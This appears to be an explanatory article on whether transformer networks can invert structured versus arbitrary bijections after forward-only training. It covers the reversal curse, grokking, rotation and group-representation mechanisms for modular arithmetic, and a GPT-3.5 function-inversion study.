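# Inverting structured and arbitrary bijections in synthetic transformer tasks

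## Bijections, inverses and what "without extra training" means

A bijection pairs each input with exactly one output and each output with exactly one input. It therefore always has an inverse, which maps each output back to its input. A person with the full list of pairs can find the inverse by reading the list from right to left. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, often can't do this. After training on questions that give the input and ask for the output, it may answer all of them and still fail when given an output and asked for the input. Researchers study the problem in small synthetic tasks, where they control every training example. Some of these tasks follow an algebraic rule, such as addition on a clock face, and others use random tables that a network can only memorize. Whether the rule helps a network find the inverse, and if so how, is an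 open question.

### A five-element example

A token is the unit of text a transformer reads, here one of the five symbols 0 to 4. The shift by 2 modulo 5 adds 2 and wraps around after 4, so it sends 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 0 and 4 to 1. Its inverse is the shift by 3. A bijection from a set to itself is also called a permutation. Five elements have 5! = 120 permutations, and only five of them are shifts. A typical permutation that isn't a shift sends 0 to 3, 1 to 0, 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 2. It also has an inverse, but no rule produces it. An arbitrary table is a bijection drawn at random, usually on many more tokens, with no description shorter than the list of its pairs.

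The five shifts belong together. They form a structured family, a set of bijections on the same tokens that obey a common rule, and each member is an operator, which a prompt can name with a token of its own. Behind the family stands a group: a set with an associative operation, an identity element (here 0, which changes nothing) and an inverse for every element. The operation table lists a ∘ b for all pairs, where ∘ is addition modulo 5:

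| ∘ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Row 2 is the shift by 2. No symbol repeats within a row, so every row is a bijection. The 120 permutations of five things also form a group, S₅, whose operation is applying one permutation and then another. Its table has 14,400 cells, and the order of the operands matters, unlike in addition.

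### Transformers, grokking and the reversal curse

A transformer isn't told that "3" is a number. Its embedding replaces each token with a learned vector, which starts at random values, and the network's layers turn the prompt's vectors into a final vector. The unembedding holds a learned vector for every possible answer. The dot product of an answer's vector with the final vector is that answer's score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a one-layer model that uses the same vectors for the embedding and the unembedding. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) points out that most large language models keep two separate sets, so "3"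 as an input and "3" as an answer start out as unrelated vectors. When a question is reversed, the token that was the input becomes the answer, and vice versa.

Between embedding and unembedding, attention lets each position collect information from other positions. Decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, restrict this with a causal mask. The mask sets the attention score for every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. The network's computation at a given position therefore cannot depend on later positions.

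Grokking is generalization that occurs long after a network has fitted its training cases. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in operation tables from a random share of their cells. On division modulo 97, with half the table in training, the network fitted the training cells in under 1,000 steps. It barely generalized before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get the unseen cells right. Training does not always lead to generalization, even when the operation has a short formula. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorized the training cells but did not generalize within the training budget, even with 95% of the table in training.

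The reversal curse comes from work on language models and involves no algebra. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) took GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts put the name first, thirty others put the description first, and each came in 30 paraphrases. When the question followed the training order, the largest model produced the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. In the opposite order, it scored 0.1% and 0.0%. When the name-first facts were tested in reverse, the correct name was not significantly more probable than a random name from the same data in any of twelve training runs across four model sizes. GPT-4 showed a milder gap on real people: it named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the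 celebrity, given the parent, only 33% of the time. That evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI can check which order its training text used.

The gap has since shrunk but not closed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Reverse questions were still harder than direct ones. In multiple choice, though, the models recognized the right answer equally well in both directions, and reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not produce directly. These results give some reason to doubt that a reversed fact is simply missing. They carry over poorly to synthetic tables, however, because a fact on the web may well have appeared in both orders, while a pair in a synthetic table does so only if the experimenter includes both.

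### Four tasks that share a name

"Inversion" covers at least four tasks, and a result on one of them says little about the rest.

A reversed query concerns a table that the network has stored in its weights, the numbers set by training. Ma and colleagues define it with two disjoint sets of N entities each and a forward relation that pairs each aᵢ with bᵢ. The network trains on all N forward facts, and at test time it receives bᵢ and must produce aᵢ. The reversal curse is failure at this task.

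Finding a missing operand means solving a ∘ ? = c, for instance 2 + ? = 1 modulo 5, where the answer is 4. With a held fixed, this is a reverse lookup in one row of the operation table. But the answer also equals a⁻¹ ∘ c, so a network that had learned the operation and the inverse of each element could calculate it forwards, without a reverse lookup. Power and colleagues got their networks to generalize on subtraction, which is a missing-operand question for addition because x − y is the number one must add to y to get x, and on division. They trained on those tables directly, so their results show that a transformer can learn missing-operand questions, but not whether one trained only on addition could answer them.

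Naming the inverse of a group element is a smaller task, with one element as input and one as output. In the example above, the inverse of 2 is 3, because 2 + 3 wraps around to 0. Modulo 97 there are only 97 such answers to learn, and a network could memorize them all and still be unable to run any operator backwards.

Undoing a permutation given in the prompt requires no stored table. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the model receives a permutation matrix P and a scrambled sequence and must recover the original order. The task is mathematically trivial, since the inverse of a permutation matrix is its transpose. But the paper proves that a simplified decoder-only transformer, built from attention layers alone, cannot do it reliably at any depth for any permutation except the identity. Information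 about some element has to move to an earlier position, and the causal mask blocks that. Without the mask, two layers are enough. Two layers are also enough with the mask if blank scratch tokens follow the input, because the model can then produce the answer at positions after everything it depends on.

A related case is looking something up backwards in a table given in the prompt. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), a network that had to repeat such lookups stalled when each step meant finding a symbol on the right of a line and reporting the one on its left. It scored almost perfectly when the prompt gave the inverse table, so that each step read left to right. The paper explicitly draws no conclusion about the reversal curse from this, which seems correct, because large models handle a single backwards step of this kind well. Berglund and colleagues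 found that GPT-4 reverses a fact without trouble once the fact is in the prompt. In an online discussion of their result, Berglund, Tong and colleagues describe the contrast as one between in-context reasoning, which uses premises in the prompt, and out-of-context reasoning, which uses premises supplied only by training.

### Counting the information

There are 97! permutations of 97 tokens, so specifying one takes log₂(97!) ≈ 505 bits, a little over five bits per token. Specifying a shift modulo 97 takes log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits, because only the size of the shift is unknown. In both cases, specifying the inverse as well takes no additional bits, because a bijection f completely determines f⁻¹ (H(f⁻¹ | f) = 0).

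A network that correctly answers all 97 forward questions about a random table must hold those 505 bits in its weights. The same bits determine the answer to every reversed question, so a lack of information can't cause the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure as a gap between storing a fact and making it accessible in the opposite order, which is almost the only explanation the bit count allows.

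The 6.6-bit figure applies only if the order of the tokens from 0 to 96 is already given, and a freshly initialized network has no such ordering.

### Structure belongs to the family

Power and colleagues gave every element of their tables its own abstract symbol. They noticed that this makes addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo a prime p the same task for the network. Every nonzero number modulo p is a power of one particular number, and multiplying powers adds their exponents, so renaming the elements turns one table into the other. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 starting from exponent 0 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so 2 × 4 = 3 corresponds to adding the exponents, 1 + 2 = 3.

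The same reasoning applies to a single mapping. Let s be the shift x → x + k modulo a prime p, with k not zero. Applying s repeatedly visits all p tokens before returning to the start, so s is a single cycle of length p. Let c be any other permutation that consists of a single cycle of length p. Matching the two cycles element by element gives a renaming σ of the tokens for which c = σ s σ⁻¹. If every token starts with its own random embedding, and the training procedure treats all tokens alike, then training on c is equivalent to training on s with the tokens renamed. The expected accuracy is therefore the same on both forward and reversed questions. So when a network trains on only one shift, the shift's regularity does not make it easier to learn than any other of the (p − 1)! single-cycle permutations, even though it takes about 498 bits to specify one of them when p = 97.

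Using separate tokens for inputs and outputs, as in Ma and colleagues' two disjoint sets, removes even the cycles. A chain such as 0 → 2 → 4 exists only if the output 2 and the input 2 are the same token. If they are different tokens, renaming inputs and outputs independently can turn any bijection on n elements into any other, so a shift has no more structure than an arbitrary table.

Renaming the tokens doesn't change how several mappings relate to one another. The shift by 1, applied twice, gives the shift by 2, whatever the tokens are called. Two random cycles on 97 tokens are almost never related in this way, because only 96 of the 96! candidates for the second cycle are powers of the first. Specifying all 97 shifts together takes at most 505 bits for the names of the elements and another 505 for the names of the operators, while specifying 97 unrelated random tables takes about 49,000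 bits.

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni et al., 2022) shows how training can turn such relations into geometry. Its toy model adds the embeddings E of the two operands and decodes the sum. Whenever i + j = m + n and both sums are in the training data, training pulls the embeddings towards Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ. With enough of these equations, the embeddings line up, and the model correctly decodes sums that were not in the training data. If one operand is fixed, as it is for a single operator, i + k = m + k implies i = m. Every equation is then trivial, and nothing pushes the embeddings into any order.

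Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, made renaming part of the task by reassigning tokens to group elements for every sequence, so an embedding could not store fixed information about an element. A four-layer transformer still learned to complete group products with near-perfect accuracy, given enough other products in the prompt, and it could also do this for groups not seen in training. One of its methods relies on the rows being bijections, so if x · b = g, then x · y cannot equal g for any other element y. On sequences that test this elimination, with 50 products in the prompt, the model scored 97%.

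An experiment that compares one shift with one random cycle therefore compares a task with itself, so the structured side has to be a family of bijections.

### How to ask for an inverse

The simplest way to test for the inverse is to train on lines that put x before y, then prompt with y and check whether the model outputs x. This prompt is ambiguous if inputs and outputs share tokens, because "2" followed by the token for "shift by 2" already has a forward answer, 4. Many set-ups therefore add a marker token that means "inverse". *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) writes forward facts as "A > B" and reversed ones as "B < A". Ma and colleagues use r₊ and r₋.

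A new marker cannot work without training. If r₋ never occurs in training, its embedding keeps its random initial values, perhaps shrunk by weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. The network would produce the same outputs if the experimenter meant r₋ as "apply the mapping twice" instead of "invert the mapping", and these outputs can't be right under both readings except where the two answers coincide. A score of zero on such a marker is therefore no evidence about inversion. In their theory, Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the embedding of r₋ is minus the embedding of r₊. They defend this as an idealized version of what pretraining (the first, general round of training on large amounts of text) does to pairs like "husband" and "wife".

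Ordinary language avoids the trouble, since training on text has already given "son of" a meaning, but it mixes the effect of the inverse word with the effect of reversed order. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training models from scratch on synthetic family relations. After "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" contains the inverse word but still leads from A to B. With suitable training data, models got more than 95% of such questions right. Accuracy fell substantially when the question led from B to A, so the main difficulty was the reversed order. The order is what matters for a bijection, because the question always starts from the output.

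### How much help counts as none

Under the strictest reading of "without extra training", the network gets forward-only training on every mapping and no inverse example of anything. The test must then use tokens that already have a trained meaning. In a structured family, if the test asks for the shift by 3 to undo the shift by 2, the network will answer correctly without inverting anything, because the person who wrote the question has already worked out the inverse. Pretrained language models never quite meet the strict standard, because so much text states facts in both orders. Ma and colleagues' remedy falls just outside it. They add statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no reversed pair and no information about who married whom, and report that a model with a billion parameters then answers up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

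A more generous reading allows inverse examples, but only of other operators. The model can then learn the marker's meaning from operators trained in both directions, and is tested on one trained only forwards. Much of the literature withholds facts instead of operators. Wang and Sun use two disjoint sets of entities. For the first set, training includes each fact (e₁, r, e₂) and its reverse (e₂, r⁻¹, e₁). For the second, training includes one of the two, picked at random, and the model is tested on the missing one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* follows a similar protocol. Berglund and colleagues also included 30 facts in both orders, and it made no difference. But 30 is very few, given that Wang and Sun's smallest training set had 2,500 entities.

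A fair comparison of structured and arbitrary bijections has to withhold whole operators rather than single pairs. One inverse pair of a shift, for example that the inverse maps 4 to 2, determines the size of the shift and so all the other pairs, whereas one inverse pair of an arbitrary table only rules out one answer for the rest. Withholding only single pairs therefore favors the structured bijections before training begins.

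The most generous reading of "without extra training" allows a newly trained readout: the experimenter freezes the network and trains a small additional layer on its internal activations to recover the input from the output. If that works, the network may already have contained the inverse in usable form. But the readout is trained on inverse pairs, and it can be large enough to learn the whole inverse by itself. A linear layer from 128 activations, the width of Power and colleagues' networks, to 97 tokens has 12,416 weights, more than enough to store the 505 bits of a random table. For an arbitrary table, only pairs that the readout never trained on can count as evidence about the frozen network.

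## The view that algebraic structure supplies the inverse

On one view, whether a network can invert a bijection depends only on the mapping. If a family of bijections follows a common rule, a network that has learned the rule doesn't need to store the operation table cell by cell. It can represent each token as something like a rotation and combine rotations to get its answers. A rotation is as easy to undo as to carry out, so a network that answers forward questions this way should have most of what it needs to answer reversed ones. An arbitrary table has no rule to learn, which on this view is why networks fail to invert it.

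### Addition as rotation

The best-studied case is addition modulo a prime. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to output a + b modulo 113 from prompts of the form "a b =". They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon fitted all of these, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also got the remaining pairs right. They then examined its weights and activations to find out how it calculated the sums.

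The embedding places each number a on a circle at the angle ωa, with coordinates cos(ωa) and sin(ωa). Here ω = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers follow one another around the circle like the hours on a clock. With k = 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a turn, so the numbers appear in a different order. The network in the main experiment relied on five such circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

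The attention layer and the multilayer perceptron (the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately) then combine the points for a and b. Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

The wrap-around at 113 needs no extra work, because 113 steps always amount to a whole number of turns.

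The output weights hold a point at the angle ωc for every possible answer c. The network takes the dot product of that point with the point for the sum:

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc)

This cosine is 1 if c is the right answer and smaller for every other c. The logit of c is a weighted sum of five such cosines, one per circle. A single circle would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 1, the cosine is 0.998 for the two numbers next to the right answer. A wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another, so adding the cosines widens the margin.

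Several checks support the account. The weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with that sum, the test loss, the error on unseen pairs, fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies improved it slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, still describes the algorithm this way.

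The circles form gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs is still poor, and that accuracy jumps only when weight decay removes the memorized answers. Before then, the network handles addition much as it would handle an arbitrary table. On the structural view, inversion should therefore be easy only after grokking, so a failed inversion test before that point isn't evidence against the view.

### From circles to matrices

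The matrix R(θ) for a rotation by angle θ has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles, so R(ωa)R(ωb) = R(ω(a + b)). This makes the rotations a group representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each group element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(a ∘ b). Every finite group has such representations, often with larger matrices.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use them in the same way for any finite group. The embeddings supply ρ(a) and ρ(b), the hidden layer multiplies the two, and the unembedding gives each candidate c the score

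tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

This score peaks at the right answer because the product is the matrix of a ∘ b ∘ c⁻¹. If c is right, that element is the identity, and its matrix is the identity matrix, whose trace equals the number of rows, d. One can choose all the matrices to be orthogonal, meaning their columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. No entry can then exceed 1, so no trace can exceed d, and only the identity matrix reaches it. A wrong answer can still tie with the right one if the representation assigns the same matrix to several elements. A representation is faithful if it never does this. For the rotations, the trace is 2cos(ω(a + b − c)), twice the earlier cosine.

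Chughtai and colleagues studied S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five things, mainly with a network that had one hidden layer and no attention. The trained network used two representations. One assigns a 4 × 4 matrix to each permutation. The other assigns +1 to every permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, so it is far from faithful. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. Networks with different random starting points learned different representations, so the group determines which representations are available but not which ones a network learns.

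Researchers dispute whether networks multiply matrices for groups like S₅. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analyzed similar networks trained on S₅ and S₆ and explained them through subgroups. A subgroup divides a group into equal-sized blocks called cosets, and in their account, the network computes which cosets contain the answer. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found further structure in such networks and combined parts of the matrix and coset accounts into a more complete one.

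The dispute matters for inversion because taking inverses turns a left coset xH of a subgroup H into a right coset Hx⁻¹. A network that encodes which left coset an element lies in may therefore not encode which left coset its inverse lies in. This problem does not arise for addition modulo a prime, because that group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity.

### Why the inverse is close at hand

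The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. Any finite group can be represented by orthogonal matrices. Averaging the dot product over all the group's matrices gives a new dot product that they all preserve, so they are all orthogonal in a basis that is orthonormal under the new product. Undoing an operator therefore uses the same numbers as applying it. For a rotation, the transpose only changes the sign of the two sines.

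Because a group contains all its inverses, a network that has learned every shift modulo n can already undo each one, since the shift by n − k undoes the shift by k. It still has to map k to n − k. On each of the network's circles, this map is a reflection across the horizontal axis. The reflection is the same for every operator, so the network would need to learn only one rule, however many operators there are.

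The score, the cosine of ω(a + b − c), depends on the operands and the answer only through the combination a + b − c. It peaks at c = a + b when a and b are fixed, and at a = c − b when b and c are fixed. In the general form, tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)) is largest when a ∘ b ∘ c⁻¹ is the identity, whichever of the three is unknown. The peak is at c ∘ b⁻¹ if a is unknown and at a⁻¹ ∘ c if b is unknown.

Addition modulo 7 is small enough to work through. Since 5 + 3 = 8, the answer to 5 + 3 is 1. With a single circle and k = 1, each candidate c gets the score cos(2π(5 + 3 − c)/7). To recover the 5 from 1 and 3, one scores each candidate a by cos(2π(a + 3 − 1)/7) instead:

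| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As c in 5 + 3 = c | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| As a in a + 3 = 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 |

The two rows contain the same seven scores in shifted positions. If one adds the circles for k = 2 and k = 3, the right candidate scores 3 in either direction and every wrong one scores −0.5.

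Using the matrices gives the same result without having to test candidates. The shift by 3 is a rotation by 3/7 of a turn, or about 154 degrees. Its transpose is a rotation by about −154 degrees, which is equivalent to 206 degrees, or 4/7 of a turn. This is the shift by 4, and applying it to 1 gives 1 + 4 = 5.

However, although the formula is symmetric, a transformer doesn't treat its three slots alike. It takes a and b as inputs and produces scores only for c. An experimenter could still recover a by running the network on every a from 0 to 6 with b = 3 and picking the one for which the answer 1 scores highest. But this also works for an arbitrary table, because trying every input shows which one leads to the given output. So the symmetry of the score doesn't by itself distinguish structured mappings from arbitrary ones.

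Structured bijections differ from arbitrary ones in that a calculation can replace the search. To undo the shift by 3, a network has to place 1 on its circles, rotate backwards by the angle for 3, and read off the answer, 5. Forward training supplies all of this except the reflection that reverses the rotation. Every number occurs both as an operand and as an answer, so 1 has a trained position on the input side and 5 has one on the output side. Nanda and colleagues let their network learn the two sides separately, yet both ended up with the same five frequencies. The advantage would be smaller if inputs and outputs used separate tokens, because a token that had only appeared as an answer would have an untrained embedding when it appeared in a question.

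Networks can learn the reflection if the training answers require it. In *Learning Words in Groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) trained small two-layer networks on expressions that contain inverses, such as aba⁻¹ba²b³ab⁻¹. On a non-commutative group with 32 elements, the median network trained on half the table answered 99.6% of unseen cases correctly. Only four elements of that group are their own inverses, so a network couldn't do this well by ignoring the inverse signs. This shows that two-layer networks can handle inverses within a group, but not that they learn inverses from forward questions. Whether training on addition alone carries over to subtraction is a separate experimental question.

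### What arbitrary tables lack

An arbitrary table on n tokens also has an orthogonal matrix, the n × n permutation matrix with a single 1 in each row and column. If inversion required only a transpose, arbitrary tables would be no harder to invert than shifts. The difference is that all the shifts modulo 97 fit into the same two dimensions, where each is a rotation by its own angle, while the permutation matrices for arbitrary tables on 97 tokens have 97 dimensions.

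For a single table, there is no real difference between a structured bijection and an arbitrary one. Any permutation splits into cycles, and a network can place each cycle on its own circle. One long cycle therefore fits into two dimensions, just as a shift does. The two kinds of bijection differ when a network has to learn two tables on the same tokens.

Two permutations generate a group, which contains every permutation you can get by applying them repeatedly in any order. Two shifts modulo 97 generate at most the 97 shifts, while two random permutations almost always generate a vast group. *Dixon's Theorem and random synchronization* (2011) recounts the theorem behind this, which John Dixon proved in 1969. As n grows, the probability approaches 1 that two random permutations of n items generate either the symmetric group Sₙ, which contains all n! permutations, or the alternating group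 Aₙ, which contains the half made of an even number of swaps. Babai later showed that this probability is 1 − 1/n, up to a term of order 1/n², which is about 99% for 97 tokens.

The exceptions hardly help, because the 1/n comes from pairs of permutations that leave the same token in place, and such pairs will usually generate all the permutations, or all the even ones, of the other 96 tokens. More generally, *A note on the probability of generating alternating or symmetric groups* (2015) proves that the chance that two permutations never mix some of the tokens with the rest is below 1/n + 2.7/n² for n of 14 or more, which is 1.1% for 97 tokens.

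Groups this large can't be represented faithfully in few dimensions. *Complex group algebras of the double covers* (2013) lists the dimensions of their irreducible representations, which are those that don't split into smaller ones. Apart from the one-dimensional ones, the smallest for Sₙ has n − 1 dimensions if n is at least 5. The same holds for Aₙ if n is at least 15, and *Huppert's Conjecture for Alternating groups* (2015) gives the same value for Aₙ. One-dimensional representations can at most distinguish even permutations from odd ones, so a faithful representation needs at least n − 1 dimensions. For two random tables on 97 tokens, that means 96 dimensions, compared with two for the shifts.

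Very small sets can be exceptions. A₅ is the group of rotations of an icosahedron, so it fits into three dimensions instead of four.

The compactness of the shifts doesn't depend on commutativity. S₅ is not commutative, but all 120 rows of its operation table, each a permutation of 120 tokens, fit into the four dimensions that Chughtai and colleagues found in their network. Two random permutations of 120 tokens would almost always need 119 dimensions, since together they would generate at least 120!/2 permutations, compared with only 120 for the rows of the S₅ table.

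Random tables also lack closure under inversion. If a network learns 97 of them forwards, the inverse of any one is almost certainly not among the other 96, so the network has not been trained on the inverses. A network that has learned all the shifts has already learned every inverse as a forward operator, because the inverse of a shift is also a shift.

The dimension argument shows only that unrelated tables have no small set of shared coordinates in which learning some operators would help with the inverses of others. It doesn't rule out a network inverting arbitrary tables, because few dimensions are convenient but not necessary, and many networks have more than they need. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained used 128 dimensions for 113 numbers, enough for full permutation matrices. Other research explores this possibility with bilinear relation matrices, whose transposes score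 the inverse relation without requiring a group structure. Alternatively, a network may answer forward questions from a stored list of pairs and never form a matrix that could be transposed.

### A model that singles out groups

In one mathematical model, the link between structure and inversion is exact. Huh, Horesh and Jeong (2025), in *Functional Compression as Occam's Razor*, analyzed a model that Dongsung Huh had proposed for completing operation tables. Each of the n symbols has three n × n matrices: A for its role as the left operand, B for its role as the right operand and C for its role as the answer. The score of a triple is

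T(a, b, c) = (1/n) Tr(A_a B_b C_c).

A perfect fit requires T = 1 whenever a ∘ b = c and T = 0 for all other triples.

Addition modulo 7 shows how this works in a group. Let A_a and B_b be the 7 × 7 permutation matrices for the shifts by a and b, and let C_c be the transpose of the matrix for the shift by c. Their product is the matrix for the shift by a + b − c. A permutation matrix has a 1 on its diagonal for each token that stays in place. The shift by 0 keeps all seven tokens in place and every other shift moves all of them, so T is 7/7 = 1 for the right answer, c = a + b (mod 7), and 0 for the others.

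In suitable coordinates, these 7 × 7 matrices split into one constant entry and the three circles with k = 1, 2 and 3. There are 56 circles modulo 113. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied worked with only five because the right answer only had to score highest, whereas in this model every wrong answer has to score exactly zero.

The model can fit any operation table perfectly, so the fit alone doesn't favor groups. The preference comes from a penalty on sensitivity, meaning how strongly the scores of the correct triples react to small changes in the matrices:

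H = Σ (‖A_a B_b‖² + ‖B_b C_c‖² + ‖C_c A_a‖²).

The sum runs over the n² triples with a ∘ b = c, and ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared magnitudes of the entries of X, divided by n. For permutation matrices, each of the three terms equals 1. The total for a group is therefore 3n², or 147 for addition modulo 7. Huh and colleagues prove that no perfect fit of any table has a lower penalty.

The proof also shows that reaching that bound requires all the matrices to be unitary (the complex counterpart of orthogonal) and A_a B_b C_c to be the identity matrix whenever a ∘ b = c. Matrix multiplication then reproduces the operation table. Since matrix multiplication is associative, the operation must be too, once its symbols are suitably renamed. So among tables in which no symbol repeats within a row or column, only those that become a group's table after relabeling the rows, columns and answers reach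 3n². Some tables with duplicate rows or columns also reach it.

At the bound, finding a missing operand is no harder than finding an answer. A_a B_b C_c = I implies B_b = A_a† C_c†, where † is the conjugate transpose. Any table with no repeated symbols in any row or column has exactly one missing operand for each question, even if the table doesn't describe a group. The group structure adds a way to calculate that operand. Because the model has no fixed inputs or outputs, it can score candidates for a, b or c equally well, which a transformer can't.

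Huh and colleagues also ran the optimization on every type of table of size 5 and 6 that has an identity element and no repeats in its rows or columns, and on random samples of 100 such tables each of size 7 and 8. Groups approached the bound, while the other tables stayed above it and tended to be further from it the more often associativity failed. These experiments suggest that structure is a matter of degree, so a table that is almost a group might be almost as easy to learn.

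It is unclear how far this carries over to transformers. The model multiplies matrices by design, and with 97 symbols it would have about 2.7 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as the transformers in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking. The proof concerns perfect fits of complete tables, and Huh and colleagues leave transformers to future work. Huh (2026), in *Open Problem*, notes that group tables have full rank, meaning no row is a combination of the others, so a preference for low-rank solutions, which weight decay encourages in simple factorization models, doesn't explain why this model favors groups. Still, transformers trained with ordinary weight decay find the circles for modular addition, so the model's penalty isn't necessary for learning a group.

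### Inverting functions in GPT-3.5

The most direct evidence that a transformer can invert a structured mapping after forward training comes from a language model. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the outputs of 19 simple integer functions, such as x + 14 and x modulo 2, each with a random six-letter name. Each training prompt was a short Python program that called a function on an integer between −99 and 98, and the model had to predict the printed result.

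About half of the 96,000 examples paired an input with its output, with roughly 13 examples for each input of each function. The rest used eight of the functions, adding or subtracting their results or applying one function after another. None of the examples had an input as its answer. The team repeated the training ten times with new names and new data.

In the inversion test, the model saw a prompt such as "Assume qwyxbb(n) = -76" and had to give a possible value of n. Any input that produced the stated output counted as correct. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models could invert functions after seeing only the opposite order in training. They show the inversion scores and the baseline in bar charts without exact values, so the paper supports the claim that the models beat the baseline but doesn't give their exact accuracy.

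The average over 19 functions is hard to interpret because most of them aren't bijections. Seven of them give the same output for several inputs. For the function that reports whether a number is even, half of all whole numbers are correct answers, so a guess is often right. Six others, such as 3x, never give the same output twice but don't reach every whole number. The remaining six are bijections: x, −x, x + 5, x − 1, x + 14 and x − 11. The first two are their own inverses, so a model could get them right by applying the function forwards. Only the last four test whether a model can undo a bijection, and x + 14 and x − 11 were among the functions with additional kinds of training examples.

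A second experiment with larger numbers provides a cleaner test. All 20 of its functions add or subtract a constant, so all are bijections and none is its own inverse. Inputs ranged from −1,999 to 1,998, which makes almost 80,000 combinations of function and input. The training set was the same size as before, but only about 48,000 of its examples were plain pairs, and more than half of the combinations probably never appeared in that form. Treutlein and colleagues report that the models still inverted functions such as x + 883. A model that only looked up stored pairs in reverse would have had no pair to find for many of these questions. The models' success therefore suggests that they calculated inverses from the rule, as the structural view predicts.

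Treutlein and colleagues suggest two reasons why the reversal curse didn't stop their models. The functions were simple, unlike the arbitrary links between new names in earlier work, and the models could use what they had learned about inverting functions in pretraining. The second reason limits what we can conclude about structure from this result. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on many examples of addition and subtraction, in both directions. Once it had inferred that a name stood for "add 883", it could use the subtraction it already knew. A small transformer trained only on an operation table has no earlier training in inverting functions.

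The models were also uneven at stating a function's definition. They got x − 1 right about 65% of the time but showed no sign of knowing x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, as if they had recognized the kind of function but not the constant. Calculating an inverse requires the exact constant, so a model that didn't know it would fail even if it knew that subtraction undoes addition.

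Later work supports the explanation from pretraining, though it doesn't repeat the inversion test. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same kind of task and tested whether it could describe the function. For 3x + 2, it was enough to train one vector and add it to the activations at the function's name, without changing the model's weights. They conjecture that the model already has an internal representation of the function and that training merely steers the name towards it. But the learned vectors had little in common with the obvious candidate, the difference between the activations for the real function and those for the invented name. Repeated training runs also produced quite different vectors, so it is unclear what exactly the model connects the name to.

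*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) addresses a different question about inversion, using newer models. It trains language models through reinforcement learning to find inputs that produce a given output, using 18 functions, and tests them on six others. Each prompt includes the function's code, so the models don't have to recall the function from their weights, and success shows that they can work backwards from a visible rule.

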